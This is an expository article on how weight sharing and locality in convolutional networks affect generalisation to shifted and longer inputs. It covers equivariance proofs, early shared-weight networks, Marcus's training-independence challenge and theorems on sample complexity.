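# Inductive biases of convolutional networks: how weight sharing affects generalisation to longer and shifted inputs

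## Shared filters, locality and two kinds of extrapolation

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model for data that lie on a grid, such as the samples of a sound recording or the pixels of an image. Like other neural networks, it is a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its input numbers and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. Training starts the weights at random values and changes them a little at a time, in the direction that lowers the error on the training examples. Backpropagation is the standard method for computing that direction for all the weights at once.

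In a fully connected network, every unit (the part of a layer that computes one output) has its own weight for every input position. In a convolutional network, each output depends only on a small neighbourhood of the input (locality), and the network applies the same few weights to every neighbourhood (weight sharing). Both properties suit inputs whose useful patterns are small and mean the same thing wherever they occur. For such inputs, the network may handle a pattern in a position where it never appeared in training, or an input larger than any in training.

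### One layer built three ways

A fully connected layer that turns 8 inputs, x(0) to x(7), into 8 outputs needs 8 × 8 = 64 weights. A locally connected layer with windows of three computes output i from x(i), x(i+1) and x(i+2). Each window has its own three weights, so the layer needs 8 × 3 = 24. The last two windows run past the end of the input, and the simplest fix is to wrap them around, so that output 7 uses x(7), x(0) and x(1). A convolutional layer uses the same windows but applies a single set of three weights, called the filter or kernel, at all 8 positions.

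The gap in the number of weights grows quickly with input size. In the lecture slides *Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li (2021) considers a vertical edge detector that subtracts from each pixel its left-hand neighbour in a 320 by 280 pixel image. A fully connected layer needs just over eight billion weights to do this. A locally connected layer, which keeps only the connections that matter, needs 178,640, and a convolutional layer needs two.

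When the three small layers receive an input of 16 numbers, the fully connected layer cannot run because it has no weights for x(8) to x(15). Enlarging it would add weights that still hold their random starting values. The locally connected layer's 8 trained windows still work, but it needs 8 new ones, which are untrained. The convolutional layer runs unchanged and produces 16 outputs.

| Layer | Weights at length 8 | Weights needed at length 16 | Of these, untrained |
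| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | 64 | 256 | 192 |
| Locally connected, windows of 3 | 24 | 48 | 24 |
| Convolutional, filter of 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

That the convolutional layer runs does not mean that its answer is right.

### The formula, channels and depth

For a filter of width K on an input of length n, the convolution is

y(i) = w(0)·x(i) + w(1)·x(i+1) + … + w(K−1)·x(i+K−1),

where positions past the end wrap around to the start. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, use this form. Their locally connected network has the same formula except that the weights also carry the position, and it therefore has as many times more weights as there are positions. Some textbooks run the index backwards, which only reverses the order of the weights. Practical networks seldom wrap their edges. They either let the output shrink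 by K−1 positions or supply padding, invented values beyond the border.

Real inputs usually carry several numbers, called channels, at each position, such as three colours for a pixel or the energy in 16 frequency bands for a moment of speech. A filter then has K weights for each of the D input channels. A layer normally has many filters, each of which produces one output channel, or feature map. A layer with C filters has C × K × D weights, plus one constant (a bias) per filter. This count does not depend on the input length n, so eight filters of width 3 on 16 channels have 384 weights whether the recording lasts a tenth of a second or an hour.

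A single layer with a filter of width 3 can only detect patterns three positions wide. Stacking layers widens the view. One output of the top layer depends on K positions of the layer beneath. Those K positions are neighbours, so their own windows overlap almost entirely, and together they cover K + (K−1) positions one layer further down. Every extra layer adds another K−1. The receptive field, the part of the input that can influence one output, is therefore

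1 + L(K−1)

for L layers of width K, provided that each filter moves one position at a time (stride 1). *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the general formula, in which a layer that moves its filter s positions at a time multiplies by s whatever the layers above it contribute. At stride 1 and width 3, four layers have a receptive field of 9, enough to cover the 8-number input. The 16-number input needs eight layers. Nothing about a longer input widens the receptive field, which depth and filter width fix before training begins.

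### Equivariance and invariance

A function f is translation equivariant if shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount: f(shift x) = shift f(x). It is translation invariant if shifting its input does not change its output: f(shift x) = f(x).

Convolving the input (0, 0, 0, 5, 1, 0, 0, 0) with the filter (1, 2, 1) gives (0, 5, 11, 7, 1, 0, 0, 0). If the 5 and the 1 move two places to the right, the input is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 1, 0) and the output is (0, 0, 0, 5, 11, 7, 1, 0), which is the old output moved two places to the right. Shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, a property called equivariance. It follows from the formula, because replacing every x(i+j) with x(i+j−s) turns y(i) into y(i−s). Applying the same nonlinear function at every position preserves equivariance, and so does stacking layers. Conversely, any linear layer that commutes with every shift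 is a convolution. Borders and downsampling (keeping only some positions of a feature map) make the equivariance of most real networks imperfect.

Summing the outputs gives invariance. The sum is 24 both before and after the shift, and the maximum stays at 11. A locally connected layer does not guarantee this. Suppose that its windows at positions 1 to 4 have learned the weights (1, 2, 1) and the others have weights of zero. It matches the convolution on the original input, but on the shifted one it produces (0, 0, 0, 5, 11, 0, 0, 0), which sums to 16. Mori and Weber point out that a locally connected network that sums over positions is in general invariant only when all its filters are the same, and it has to learn to make them the same from data.

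Convolutional layers on their own are thus equivariant, and whether a network is invariant depends on what comes after them. Many networks end in a fully connected layer, which has separate weights for each position of the last feature map. In *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kauderer-Abrams (2018) moved handwritten digits around the frame, measured how much the output changed, and found that architecture alone did not make small networks of this kind invariant.

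### Early networks with shared weights

The design was meant to tolerate shifts from the start. Kunihiko Fukushima had built a network called the cognitron, which treated the same pattern at two positions as two different patterns. In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) fixed this by arranging cells in planes, a design modelled on the visual system of vertebrates. All the cells in a plane have the same input connections, but each cell covers a different part of the image. Training used no labels. When a pattern appeared, the procedure picked at most one strongly responding cell in each plane, strengthened its connections, and made the same change to every other cell in the plane. Each layer of these cells fed a second layer, whose cells responded if at least one input cell in their area was strongly active, so a small shift made no difference. Receptive fields grew with depth until, in the last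 layer, one cell per plane covered the whole input. In computer simulations, each pattern excited just one of these final cells after training, regardless of its position.

Speech has the same difficulty in time, because a sound's starting point is not known in advance. In *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks*, Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues (1989) trained a network to distinguish the consonants B, D and G from 15 frames of sound, each 10 milliseconds long with 16 frequency measurements. The first layer applied 8 units to every window of 3 frames, the second applied 3 units to every window of 5 positions in the first layer's output, and the output layer summed the evidence for each consonant over time. By the receptive-field formula, the first layer added 2 positions and the second added 4, so each second-layer unit depended on 7 frames.

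During training, they ran backpropagation as though every copy of a unit were separate, then changed all the copies by the average of the resulting corrections. An event late in one recording therefore altered the weights that would later detect the same event early in another. On 1,946 test sounds from three speakers, the network was right 98.5% of the time, against 93.7% for the best of their hidden Markov models, a leading method of the day. They did not test the same network without weight sharing, so the comparison supports the design as a whole rather than weight sharing alone.

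Also in 1989, Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories combined the two lines of work by using backpropagation on images. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues trained a network to read digits from postal codes on US mail. Its first layer had four feature maps of 576 units, and all the units in a map used the same 26 weights (a 5 by 5 window and a bias). The full network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 free parameters, and it misread 3.4% of the test digits. They credited weight sharing to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, who had described it in 1986, and compared their alternation of detecting and averaging layers to the neocognitron. They also noted that shifting the input shifts the feature map and otherwise leaves it unchanged. They called this "a certain level of shift invariance", but it is now called equivariance.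 The network's output layer was still fully connected.

### Inductive bias, and what training finds

LeCun and colleagues argued that a fully connected network powerful enough for the task would have far too many parameters to generalise. In an earlier small comparison, LeCun drew 120 digits on a computer, placed each at four neighbouring horizontal positions to make 480 images, trained five networks on 320 of them and tested on the other 160. All five fitted the training images perfectly. Test accuracy was 80.0% for the network with no hidden layer, 87.0% for a fully connected network with a hidden layer, 88.5% for a locally connected one, 94.0% for one with a single shared-weight layer, and 98.4% for one with two.

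The experiment was tiny, and it favoured sharing, because many test images were shifted copies of training images. But it illustrates inductive bias, which is whatever in the architecture or the training makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The five networks fit the training data equally well, so something else made them answer differently on new images. Parameter count alone does not explain the difference, since the locally connected network had 1,226 free parameters and the best network had 1,060, yet their test accuracies were ten percentage points apart.

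It would be natural to conclude that the fully connected network could not represent the better solution. It could. Written as an 8 × 8 table of weights, the convolutional layer from the earlier example looks like this:

- row 0: w(0), w(1), w(2), 0, 0, 0, 0, 0
- row 1: 0, w(0), w(1), w(2), 0, 0, 0, 0
- and so on, one step to the right each time, down to row 7: w(1), w(2), 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, w(0)

A fully connected layer can hold any table of 64 numbers, including this one. With several channels it needs one unit for each position of each feature map, and a fully connected network with enough units can copy any convolutional network that takes inputs of the same fixed length. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) start their analysis from this fact in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* Practitioners had long said that convolutional networks have a better inductive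 bias, meaning roughly that they suit images and need fewer parameters. But training could in principle set a fully connected network's unneeded weights to zero and make the rest equal across positions, so what the networks can express cannot explain the difference between them. The difference has to come from the architecture and the training algorithm together.

In the small example, training does not find the table above unaided because ordinary gradient descent adjusts each of the 64 weights separately. Forty of the entries must be zero, and the other 24 must be three values repeated eight times, but nothing in the procedure pulls the weights in row 6 towards those in row 1. If x(6) is zero in every training example, the weights attached to it are never updated. They keep their random starting values, and this does not increase the training error. In the convolutional layer, all eight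 rows use the same three weights, so training cannot make the rows differ.

### Position and length

Ordinary generalisation means correct behaviour on new examples of the same kind as those in training. Position extrapolation means correct behaviour on a pattern at a position where it never appeared in training, and length extrapolation means correct behaviour on inputs longer or larger than any in training.

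Suppose the task is to report whether a row of 8 numbers contains a 5. The other numbers are all close to 1, and in training the 5 appears only in the first four positions. A new row with a 5 at position 2 and slightly different numbers around it tests ordinary generalisation. A row with the 5 at position 6 tests position extrapolation. A row of 16 numbers tests length extrapolation, even if the 5 is at position 2.

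A fully connected network can run on the row with the 5 at position 6, though its output may well be wrong, but it cannot run on the row of 16.

Success at new positions does not guarantee success at new lengths either. Suppose a network applies the filter (1, 2, 1) again, adds up the outputs, and answers yes if the total exceeds 40. At length 8, the total is about 32 for a row without a 5 and about 48 for a row with one, wherever the 5 is, so the network extrapolates perfectly to new positions. At length 16, a row without a 5 gives about 64, so the network answers yes to every row. The filter responds to a 5 as it did before, but the total has grown because there are more positions to add. Taking the maximum instead of the sum would have avoided this particular failure, since the maximum is about 4 without a 5 and about 12 with one at either length.

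Longer inputs can also contain patterns that do not fit in shorter ones. If the answer depends on comparing two marks, a row of 8 numbers can hold them at most seven places apart. In a row of 100 they can be much farther apart, and once they are more than eight places apart, no unit in a stack of four layers with a receptive field of 9 depends on both.

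## What weight sharing guarantees at positions never seen in training

Convolutions are the only linear layers that commute with every shift. When a pattern appears at a position where it never appeared in training, a trained filter therefore gives the same response as it would elsewhere, shifted to the new position.

### Why only convolutions commute with shifts

A linear layer on a grid of N positions that wraps around at the ends is a table of weights W, where W[m, n] is the weight from input position n to output position m. If x(n) is the input at position n, output m is the sum of W[m, n]·x(n) over all n. Shifting the input by s places moves the value x(n−s) to position n.

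There are two ways to combine the layer with a shift:

- Shift first, then apply the layer. Output m is the sum of W[m, n]·x(n−s), which is the same as the sum of W[m, n+s]·x(n).
- Apply the layer first, then shift. Output m is the old output m−s, which is the sum of W[m−s, n]·x(n).

These agree for every possible input only if each x(n) has the same weight in both sums:

W[m−s, n] = W[m, n+s] for all m, n and s.

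Setting s = m gives W[0, n] = W[m, n+m], so row m is row 0 moved m places to the right. A single row of weights w therefore determines the whole table, with W[m, n] = w(n−m), and the layer computes y(m) = w(0)·x(m) + w(1)·x(m+1) + …, which is the convolution formula. Conversely, every convolution meets the condition, because both sides become w(n−m+s). Jespersen (2026) gives essentially this proof in *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, with the index running the other way, and concludes that weight sharing is the only way to satisfy a symmetry requirement, and more than a way to save parameters.

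*RotaTouille* (2025) derives the same result by writing any input as a sum of scaled spikes, where a spike is 1 at one position and 0 everywhere else. If a linear layer commutes with shifts, its response to a spike at position 5 is its response to a spike at position 0, moved five places. Its response to a single spike therefore determines its response to every input.

Real layers also add a constant, called the bias, to each output. The theorem in *Restore Translation Using Equivariant Neural Networks* (2023) requires this constant to be the same at every position, which is why a convolutional layer has one bias per filter rather than one per output.

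A network still commutes with shifts when it includes nonlinear functions and many layers. A function that acts on each number separately, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, gives the same result whether it is applied before or after a shift. If two layers f and g commute with shifts, then g(f(shift x)) = g(shift f(x)) = shift g(f(x)), and the same step covers any number of layers.

This argument does not depend on training, so a network with random weights is exactly as equivariant as a trained one. In *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) checked the corresponding property in a network for graphs, whose answer should not depend on how the vertices are numbered. They measured a deviation of exactly 0.0, independently of training.

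The proof also holds for large filters. On a grid of 8 positions, a filter with 8 weights commutes with shifts just as a filter with 3 does, so Jespersen treats locality as a separate bias.

### A detector trained on half of its input

Suppose a layer has to mark every place where two 1s stand side by side in a row of eight 0s and 1s. For the row (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) the correct output is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), with a 1 where the pair begins. A filter of width 2 can do this with the formula

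y(i) = max(0, x(i) + x(i+1) − 1),

which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise 0. In every training row, however, the last four entries are zero. That leaves 16 possible training rows out of 256 possible rows.

The dense (fully connected) layer has 64 weights, plus a constant for each output. Backpropagation changes the weight W[m, n] in proportion to the error signal at output m times the input x(n). For n from 4 to 7, x(n) is zero in every training row, so the change is zero and these 32 weights, half of the total, keep their random initial values.

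For the test input (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0), output 5 should be 1, but the layer computes max(0, W[5, 5] + W[5, 6] + constant). If the two weights started at 0.3 and −0.2, they add up to 0.1. The constant cannot raise this sum, because output 5 must be zero for the training row of eight zeros, and a perfect fit there requires a constant of zero or less. So the output is at most 0.1.

The convolutional layer uses the same two weights and one constant at every position in the row. In training, the first four entries take every combination of 0s and 1s, so all four possible windows, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), occur. A filter that gets every training row right must get all four windows right. Every window in the 256 rows is one of those four, so the filter is right on all 256 rows, including those with several pairs in the last half.

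This requires both sharing and locality. Locality cuts the number of different windows to four, and sharing means each needs to occur only once, at any position. A locally connected layer with windows of two fails here because its window at position 5 receives only zeros in training.

Adding more layers to the dense network would not help, because the correction in its first layer is still an error signal times x(n), which is zero. Weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls all weights towards zero, would remove the random values. The last four entries would then have no effect, and output 5 would still not respond to the pair.

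The failure also does not depend on the unused entries being zero. If they were always 1, the four weights from those entries to a given output would receive the same correction at every step, so training would determine only their sum and the differences between them would stay random.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Identity Crisis*, proved a version of this for a dense layer that learns to reproduce its input from a single training image. Each step of gradient descent only adds a multiple of the training image to each row of weights. The trained layer therefore reproduces the part of a new input that is proportional to the training image and multiplies the perpendicular remainder by the random starting weights. In the pair detector, the last four entries are likewise perpendicular to every training row. When the training image was a handwritten 7, the outputs for images that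 had little in common with it looked like noise.

Their theorem for a single convolutional layer follows the same logic as the four windows. The bound on the error depends on how many linearly independent patches the training image contains, where a patch is the piece of the image under the filter. A 5 by 5 filter on a greyscale image has 25 weights, so 25 independent patches guarantee that the layer learns to copy any image. A 28 by 28 image has 784 patches, one centred on each pixel. Adding a blank border gives more patches but no new independent ones, so it does not improve the bound.

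To close the gap, the dense layer would need training rows with pairs in all eight places, because each output has its own weights. A pair at positions 2 and 3, for example, does nothing to train output 5. The next section covers theorems on how many examples this requires.

Showing the network other patterns at every position may not be enough. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) studied this problem with rotations, which convolutions do not build in. Networks were trained on handwritten digits, each turned to eight angles, but with the upright position withheld for one of the ten digits. A dense network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer (a network that relates image patches by learned similarity) all did well on new examples at the angles they had trained on. All three did considerably worse on the withheld upright digit,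 and training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help. Accuracy rose gradually with the number of angles.

Their theory, which treats networks as infinitely wide, explains this. Such a network fills in the missing case from nearby training examples, so it succeeds when the classes are far apart and the rotated copies lie close together. It does not infer from nine digits that rotating a digit doesn't change which digit it is. They leave open whether networks in other training regimes could make this inference.

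### Copying digits and recognising word patterns

Cognitive scientists had earlier used the zero-gradient argument against neural networks as models of the mind. In 2001, Gary Marcus named the property "training independence". He argued that networks adjust the weights from each input unit independently, so a unit that is never active in training learns nothing. James McClelland and David Plaut, who disputed other conclusions Marcus had drawn, agreed that neural networks generalise only when the activity patterns of old and new inputs overlap to some extent. Earlier attempts to meet Marcus's challenges mostly supplied that overlap by coding the inputs cleverly or by pretraining.

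In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, Mitchell and Bowers (2021) took two of those challenges and left the inputs without overlap. In each, they compared a convolutional network with an otherwise identical network that had a fully connected layer in place of the convolution. Both networks reached 100% on the training data in both tasks.

In 1998, Marcus set the task of copying a five-digit binary number. The training set is the 16 even numbers from 0 to 30, which all end in 0, and the test set is the 16 odd numbers, which all end in 1. People copy the odd numbers without trouble. Mitchell and Bowers compared a single dense layer with a single convolutional layer, each with five inputs and five outputs. They trained each for 1,000 passes and counted an answer as correct only if all five digits were right. Over 100 runs from different random starting weights,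 the dense layer averaged 12% on the odd numbers and the convolutional layer averaged 100%.

The low score follows from the untrained weights. An odd number is the even number just below it with the final 0 changed to a 1. Once the dense layer fits the even numbers exactly, its output for an odd number is the correct copy of that even number plus the five weights from the last input digit, which still have their starting values. The odd number is copied correctly only if the starting weight from the last input digit to the last output digit exceeds the cut-off of 0.5 and the other four weights don't push any digit across the cut-off. Occasionally a run will meet both conditions, which would explain why the score is not zero.

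The gap between convolutional and dense layers can be far smaller when every input position varies in training. Howard and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a dense one, each with about 40,000 weights, to sort elliptic curves (a type of equation from number theory) into two classes. Each curve was given as a sequence of 1,229 numbers. On new curves, the convolutional network was right 99.88% of the time and the dense one 99.13%. Both scores were close to the maximum, so the task could not have shown a large difference, but it does illustrate how a failure like the one on odd numbers can go unnoticed in ordinary test scores.

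The other task comes from a 1999 experiment by Marcus and colleagues with seven-month-old infants. The infants listened to three-word sequences with one structure, either ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"). They then heard sequences of new words and on the whole paid more attention to the unfamiliar structure. A network that Marcus and colleagues trained on the same data did not generalise in this way.

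Here the words are new but their positions are not, so Mitchell and Bowers treated words as if they were positions. The input is a table with a row for each of twelve words and a column for each of the three time steps. In "wo fe wo", the row for "wo" is (1, 0, 1) and the row for "fe" is (0, 1, 0). In "wo fe fe", the rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The convolutional network applies two filters of three weights each to every row and takes the maximum of each filter's output over the twelve words. A filter that responds to (1, 0, 1) detects ABA, whichever word has that row. Because each filter covers one word at a time, reordering the vocabulary doesn't change the network's output.

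Training used 32 sequences, and the test used four sequences built from words absent from training. Like the convolutional network, the fully connected version had 24 hidden units and took maxima. It scored 45%, roughly what guessing would give, but the convolutional network scored 100%. Both scores are averages over 100 runs, as in the digit task.

Both experiments are tiny, and their test sets contain little beyond the symmetry being tested. But 16 numbers are enough to show that a neural network trained by ordinary gradient descent can generalise to inputs that share no active unit with its training data. Convolution had been available for almost two decades when Marcus set the copying task.

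Mitchell and Bowers accept the diagnosis that training independence limits standard networks, and they remove it by tying the weights together. They compare a shared filter to a variable in algebra. The rule "the first item is the same as the third" mentions no particular word, and a filter copied across all words has the same effect. So the result refutes the claim that neural networks cannot generalise in this way, but not the weaker claim that they need built-in structure to do it. In 2018, Marcus included translation invariance in a list of things he thought any human-like system would need from the start. In both experiments, the researchers worked out which symmetry the task had and built it in by hand.

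The dense layer's failure is also more understandable than it looks. Mitchell and Bowers imagine a version of the copying task that uses a different arbitrary symbol for each digit at each position and scrambles the order of the output symbols. People would struggle to guess the answer for a symbol they had not seen. The dense layer's task is similar, because nothing in its design links input position 5 to output position 5, or position 5 to position 4.

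### What the guarantee leaves out

Equivariance is a fact about the function that the network computes. To get from there to a correct answer at a new position takes two more premises. Write f for the network and t for the correct answer. If the network is right on x, and if the task itself commutes with shifts, then

f(shift x) = shift f(x) = shift t(x) = t(shift x).

If the network is wrong on x, the same symmetry carries the mistake to every position.

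If the task does not commute with shifts, the guarantee forces errors. Suppose the task is now to tell whether a five-digit binary number is odd. The rows 00010 and 00001 are shifted copies of each other, so a convolutional network that takes the maximum over all positions must give them the same answer, whatever its weights. One of the two answers is therefore wrong, and training cannot fix it. A dense layer can solve the task with a single nonzero weight.

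Weight sharing also does not determine which function training will find among those that fit the data. Zhang and colleagues trained convolutional networks of various depths to reproduce a single image of a 7. Networks of up to five layers learned to copy almost any image. A 20-layer network learned to output the 7 whatever the input was.

An exactly equivariant network could not have produced the same 7 for every input, because a constant output must equal all its own shifted copies, and only a uniform image does. These networks padded their images at the edges, which breaks exact equivariance, and the deep ones built up the 7 from the image borders inwards over many layers. In five-layer networks, copies grew blurrier as the filters widened from 5 by 5 to 57 by 57, and filters that covered the whole image produced a strong bias towards a constant output. More data can overcome this bias.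 A 20-layer network trained on 60,000 digits came close to copying images that were not digits, while two dense networks with the same training did not.

The proof assumed a grid that wraps around and a filter that moves one position at a time. *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks* (2021) shows that when the filter moves s positions at a time, the layer still commutes with shifts by multiples of s, but in general not with other shifts.

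The last assumption concerns the output stage, the final layers that turn a feature map into an answer. Suppose the pair detector has to report whether a row contains a pair anywhere, and a dense output layer with eight weights takes the filter's eight outputs as input. In training, pairs can begin only at positions 0, 1 and 2, so the other five filter outputs are always zero. The five weights applied to them receive no gradient and keep their random initial values. The filter marks a pair at position 5 correctly, but the output layer then multiplies that mark by one of these random weights. Taking the maximum of the eight outputs instead would give the right answer.

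Perin and Deny proved a general version of this for infinitely wide networks, whose predictions depend on the inputs only through a similarity measure fixed by the architecture. If the network averages each feature map over all positions, an image is as similar to its shifted copies as it is to itself, so whatever the network learns about one copy applies to all of them. With a dense output layer, the similarity generally changes with the shift. They tested both designs on handwritten digits shifted sideways with wrap-around edges, leaving one shifted copy out of training. The averaging network's error on the missing copy was zero to numerical precision, but the network with the dense output layer did not generalise well.

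## How many examples weight sharing and locality save

The dense layer in the pair detector failed because half of its inputs never varied in training. Training on rows with pairs in every position would remove that failure. The architectures would then differ only in sample complexity, the number of training examples each needs to reach a given error. Since 2020, several groups have proved sizeable gaps in sample complexity for particular tasks, and some of the proofs distinguish the savings due to weight sharing from those due to locality.

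### Why the training algorithm has to enter the argument

A wide enough fully connected network can represent any convolutional network. Someone could therefore fit a small convolutional network, copy its filter into the fully connected network's weights, and need no extra examples. So a proof that fully connected networks need more examples has to assume something about the training algorithm.

Li and colleagues use a symmetry of gradient descent, which treats all rotations of the input alike when it trains a fully connected network. A rotation here means any linear transformation of the input numbers that preserves lengths and angles. Applied to an image, it replaces each pixel with a weighted mixture of all the pixels, which usually has nothing to do with turning the picture. Shuffling the pixels in a fixed order is a special case.

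Comparing two networks during training shows why the symmetry holds. Network A trains on examples x, and one unit in its first layer starts with weights w. Network B trains on the rotated examples Rx, and the corresponding unit starts with Rw, where R is the rotation.

- The unit in A computes the weighted sum w·x. Rotations preserve such sums, so Rw·Rx gives the same number, and the two networks produce the same outputs and make the same errors.
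- Backpropagation changes the weights in A by some multiple of x, and the weights in B by the same multiple of Rx.
- After the step, B's weights are therefore still the rotated version of A's, and the argument repeats for the next step.

The last step of the proof uses the Gaussian starting weights. Independent draws from a bell curve have no preferred direction, so the rotated weights Rw are exactly as likely a starting point as w. Averaged over random starts, a fully connected network therefore learns a rotated task as well as the original. Shuffling the pixels of every photograph in the same way doesn't make the fully connected network perform worse, but it generally hurts a convolutional network because the shuffle separates neighbouring pixels.

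The symmetry holds with momentum, weight decay and changes in the learning rate. It does not hold for Adam and AdaGrad, which adjust the step size for each weight separately, but fully connected networks trained with those methods still treat all reorderings of the input alike.

### Order d² examples against a constant number

Suppose every input has d numbers, one of which is +1 or −1 and the rest zero, and the label is the sign of the nonzero number. If rotating all the training and test inputs together leaves a network's predictions unchanged, its prediction for a new input can depend only on that input's dot products with the training inputs. With fewer than d/2 training examples, at least half of the new inputs have their nonzero number in a position where no training example did. Their dot products are all zero, so the network does no better than chance on them and is wrong at least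 a quarter of the time overall. A convolutional network with a filter of width 1 that sums its outputs has a single weight to learn, and one example is enough to determine its sign.

In the main theorem of Li and colleagues, the inputs are 2d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label indicates whether the sum of the squares of the first d is greater than that of the last d. For any training method that is unaffected by rotating all the training and test inputs together, the number of examples needed to get below a certain fixed error grows at least in proportion to d². A suitable two-layer convolutional network needs a number of examples that depends on the target error but not on d.

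The d² comes from counting rotated copies of the task. Rotating Gaussian inputs doesn't change their distribution, so a method that learns this task also learns every rotated copy with the same number of examples. Take d = 1 and call the two inputs x and z. Rotating by 45 degrees gives (x+z)/√2 and (x−z)/√2, and the difference of their squares is 2xz, so the label in this copy is the sign of xz. For larger d, the copies include the sign of x·(Uz) for every d-dimensional rotation U, where x and z are now the two halves of the input. Such a rotation has d(d−1)/2 free parameters, or 499,500 for d = 1,000. Each training label gives at most one bit about which copy is correct, so the method needs on the order of d² labels.

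The convolutional network needs fewer examples because it does not have to account for the rotated copies. It pools its filter's responses over blocks of the input, and if the blocks match the two halves, only a few numbers are left to fit. Gradient descent on the output layer alone can fit them. The task is an odd choice for showing the benefit of weight sharing, though, because it is not translation invariant. A shift by d places, with wrap-around, swaps the halves and reverses the label. The network gains here because its design keeps the input numbers apart and groups them in a useful way.

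With numerical targets, the bound has no unknown constants. The target is a sum of the squares of d Gaussian inputs, with unknown weights. To bring the squared error down to a fraction ε of the average squared target, a method that treats all rotations of the inputs alike needs at least d(d+3)/2 × (1−ε) − 1 examples, while a convolutional network needs at most d. For d = 20 and ε = 0.1, the first method needs at least 206 examples and the convolutional network at most 20.

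For Adam and AdaGrad the proven gap is smaller but still grows with the input size. The task is to tell whether the two white pixels in a black row of d pixels are adjacent or have one black pixel between them. Suppose the test image has pixels 50 and 51 lit, and no training image lights 51 or 52. Swapping pixels 51 and 52 leaves every training image unchanged but separates the pair in the test image. A method that is unaffected by reordering the pixels in every image must give both versions of the test image the same answer, on average over its random starts, so it cannot reliably get both right. Li and colleagues prove that such methods need at least d/10 examples to reduce the error to 25%, which is 1,000 examples for a row of 10,000 pixels. A two-layer convolutional network that fits its training data needs only 12 examples to make no errors with 99.9% probability, whatever the length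 of the row.

In another experiment, networks classified images by whether the first colour channel outweighed the second. On both random noise and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, convolutional networks with 10 channels per hidden layer consistently beat fully connected ones with thousands of hidden units.

### A signal hidden in one of k patches

None of these results includes a locally connected network, so we cannot tell from them how much of the gap comes from locality and how much from weight sharing. Wang and Wu (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks*, added that network to the comparison and proved gaps between all three architectures on a simple regression task. They found that weight sharing and locality break different symmetries of the learning process.

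Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, objected that the tasks in both papers look little like vision. The labels compare or multiply sums of squares from different parts of the input, so there is no object that could move against a background. In their own task, each input consists of k patches of d numbers. One patch, chosen at random, contains either a pattern or its negative, and all kd numbers have Gaussian noise of variance σ² added. The pattern is unknown, has length 1 and is the same in every example. The network must output its sign.

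All three networks have k hidden units and add up the units' outputs. Each unit outputs zero unless the absolute value of its weighted sum exceeds a threshold, which suppresses patches that contain only noise. In the fully connected network, each unit has kd weights. In the locally connected network, each unit covers its own patch with its own d weights, and in the convolutional network, all the units share the same d weights.

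For k = 10 and d = 20, the bounds come to the following numbers, leaving out constants, logarithms and a common factor σ²:

| Network | Needs at least | Gradient descent succeeds with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | k²d = 2,000 | no bound given |
| Locally connected | kd = 200 | k(k+d) = 300 |
| Convolutional | no bound given | k+d = 30 |

Because of the missing constants, these numbers are useful for comparing the architectures and don't predict how many examples a real run would take.

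The factor d appears everywhere because the pattern has d unknown numbers. Training a fully connected network treats all rotations of the 200 inputs alike, so the proof can work with a rotated copy of the task. In that copy, the pattern in patch 1 and the pattern in patch 2 are perpendicular directions in a 200-dimensional space, and nothing identifies them as the same pattern. The network has to find ten such directions, and even after it finds nine, the tenth can lie anywhere in a 191-dimensional space. Finding one direction in about kd dimensions through the noise takes order kd examples that contain it, and only one example in k does, so the network needs order k × kd examples in total.

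The locally connected network saves one factor of k because its wiring already fixes where the patches are. Each filter must find a direction in d = 20 dimensions, which takes on the order of d examples. The other factor of k remains because only a tenth of the examples have the signal in any given patch, and what one filter learns doesn't carry over to the others.

In the convolutional network, every example helps train the same 20 weights, so one would expect d examples to suffice. The k in k+d comes from the analysis of gradient descent. Lahoti and colleagues call it an artifact, though they suspect that efficient algorithms may really need the extra examples. Their training procedure takes two steps. After the first, the filter points only partly towards the pattern (the cosine of the angle is about 0.39 for these numbers, again ignoring constants), but this is enough for the threshold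 to suppress most of the noise patches. The second step then brings the filter close to the pattern.

Because of that extra k, the theorem proves an advantage of only kd/(k+d) for the convolutional network over the locally connected one. This ratio is 6.7 here and always smaller than both k and d. With 1,000 patches of 9 numbers each, the proven saving is about 9-fold, but the true saving is 1,000-fold if the extra k is an artifact.

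The task illustrates Wang and Wu's remark about symmetries. Training the fully connected network treats all rotations of the whole input alike. For the locally connected network, this symmetry covers only rotations within patches, which can differ from patch to patch. For the convolutional network, the rotation must also be the same in every patch. Because this symmetry still includes all rotations within a patch, even the convolutional network has to learn the pattern's d numbers from scratch.

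### Patterns that stay in one place

Weight sharing saves no examples when the pattern always appears in the same place. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, studied inputs of n bits whose label depends on a short run of consecutive bits in a fixed position. If the run is about log n bits long, gradient descent learns the task with a convolutional network whose size and training time grow only polynomially with n. The proof also works for a locally connected network, because it doesn't require the filters to be the same.

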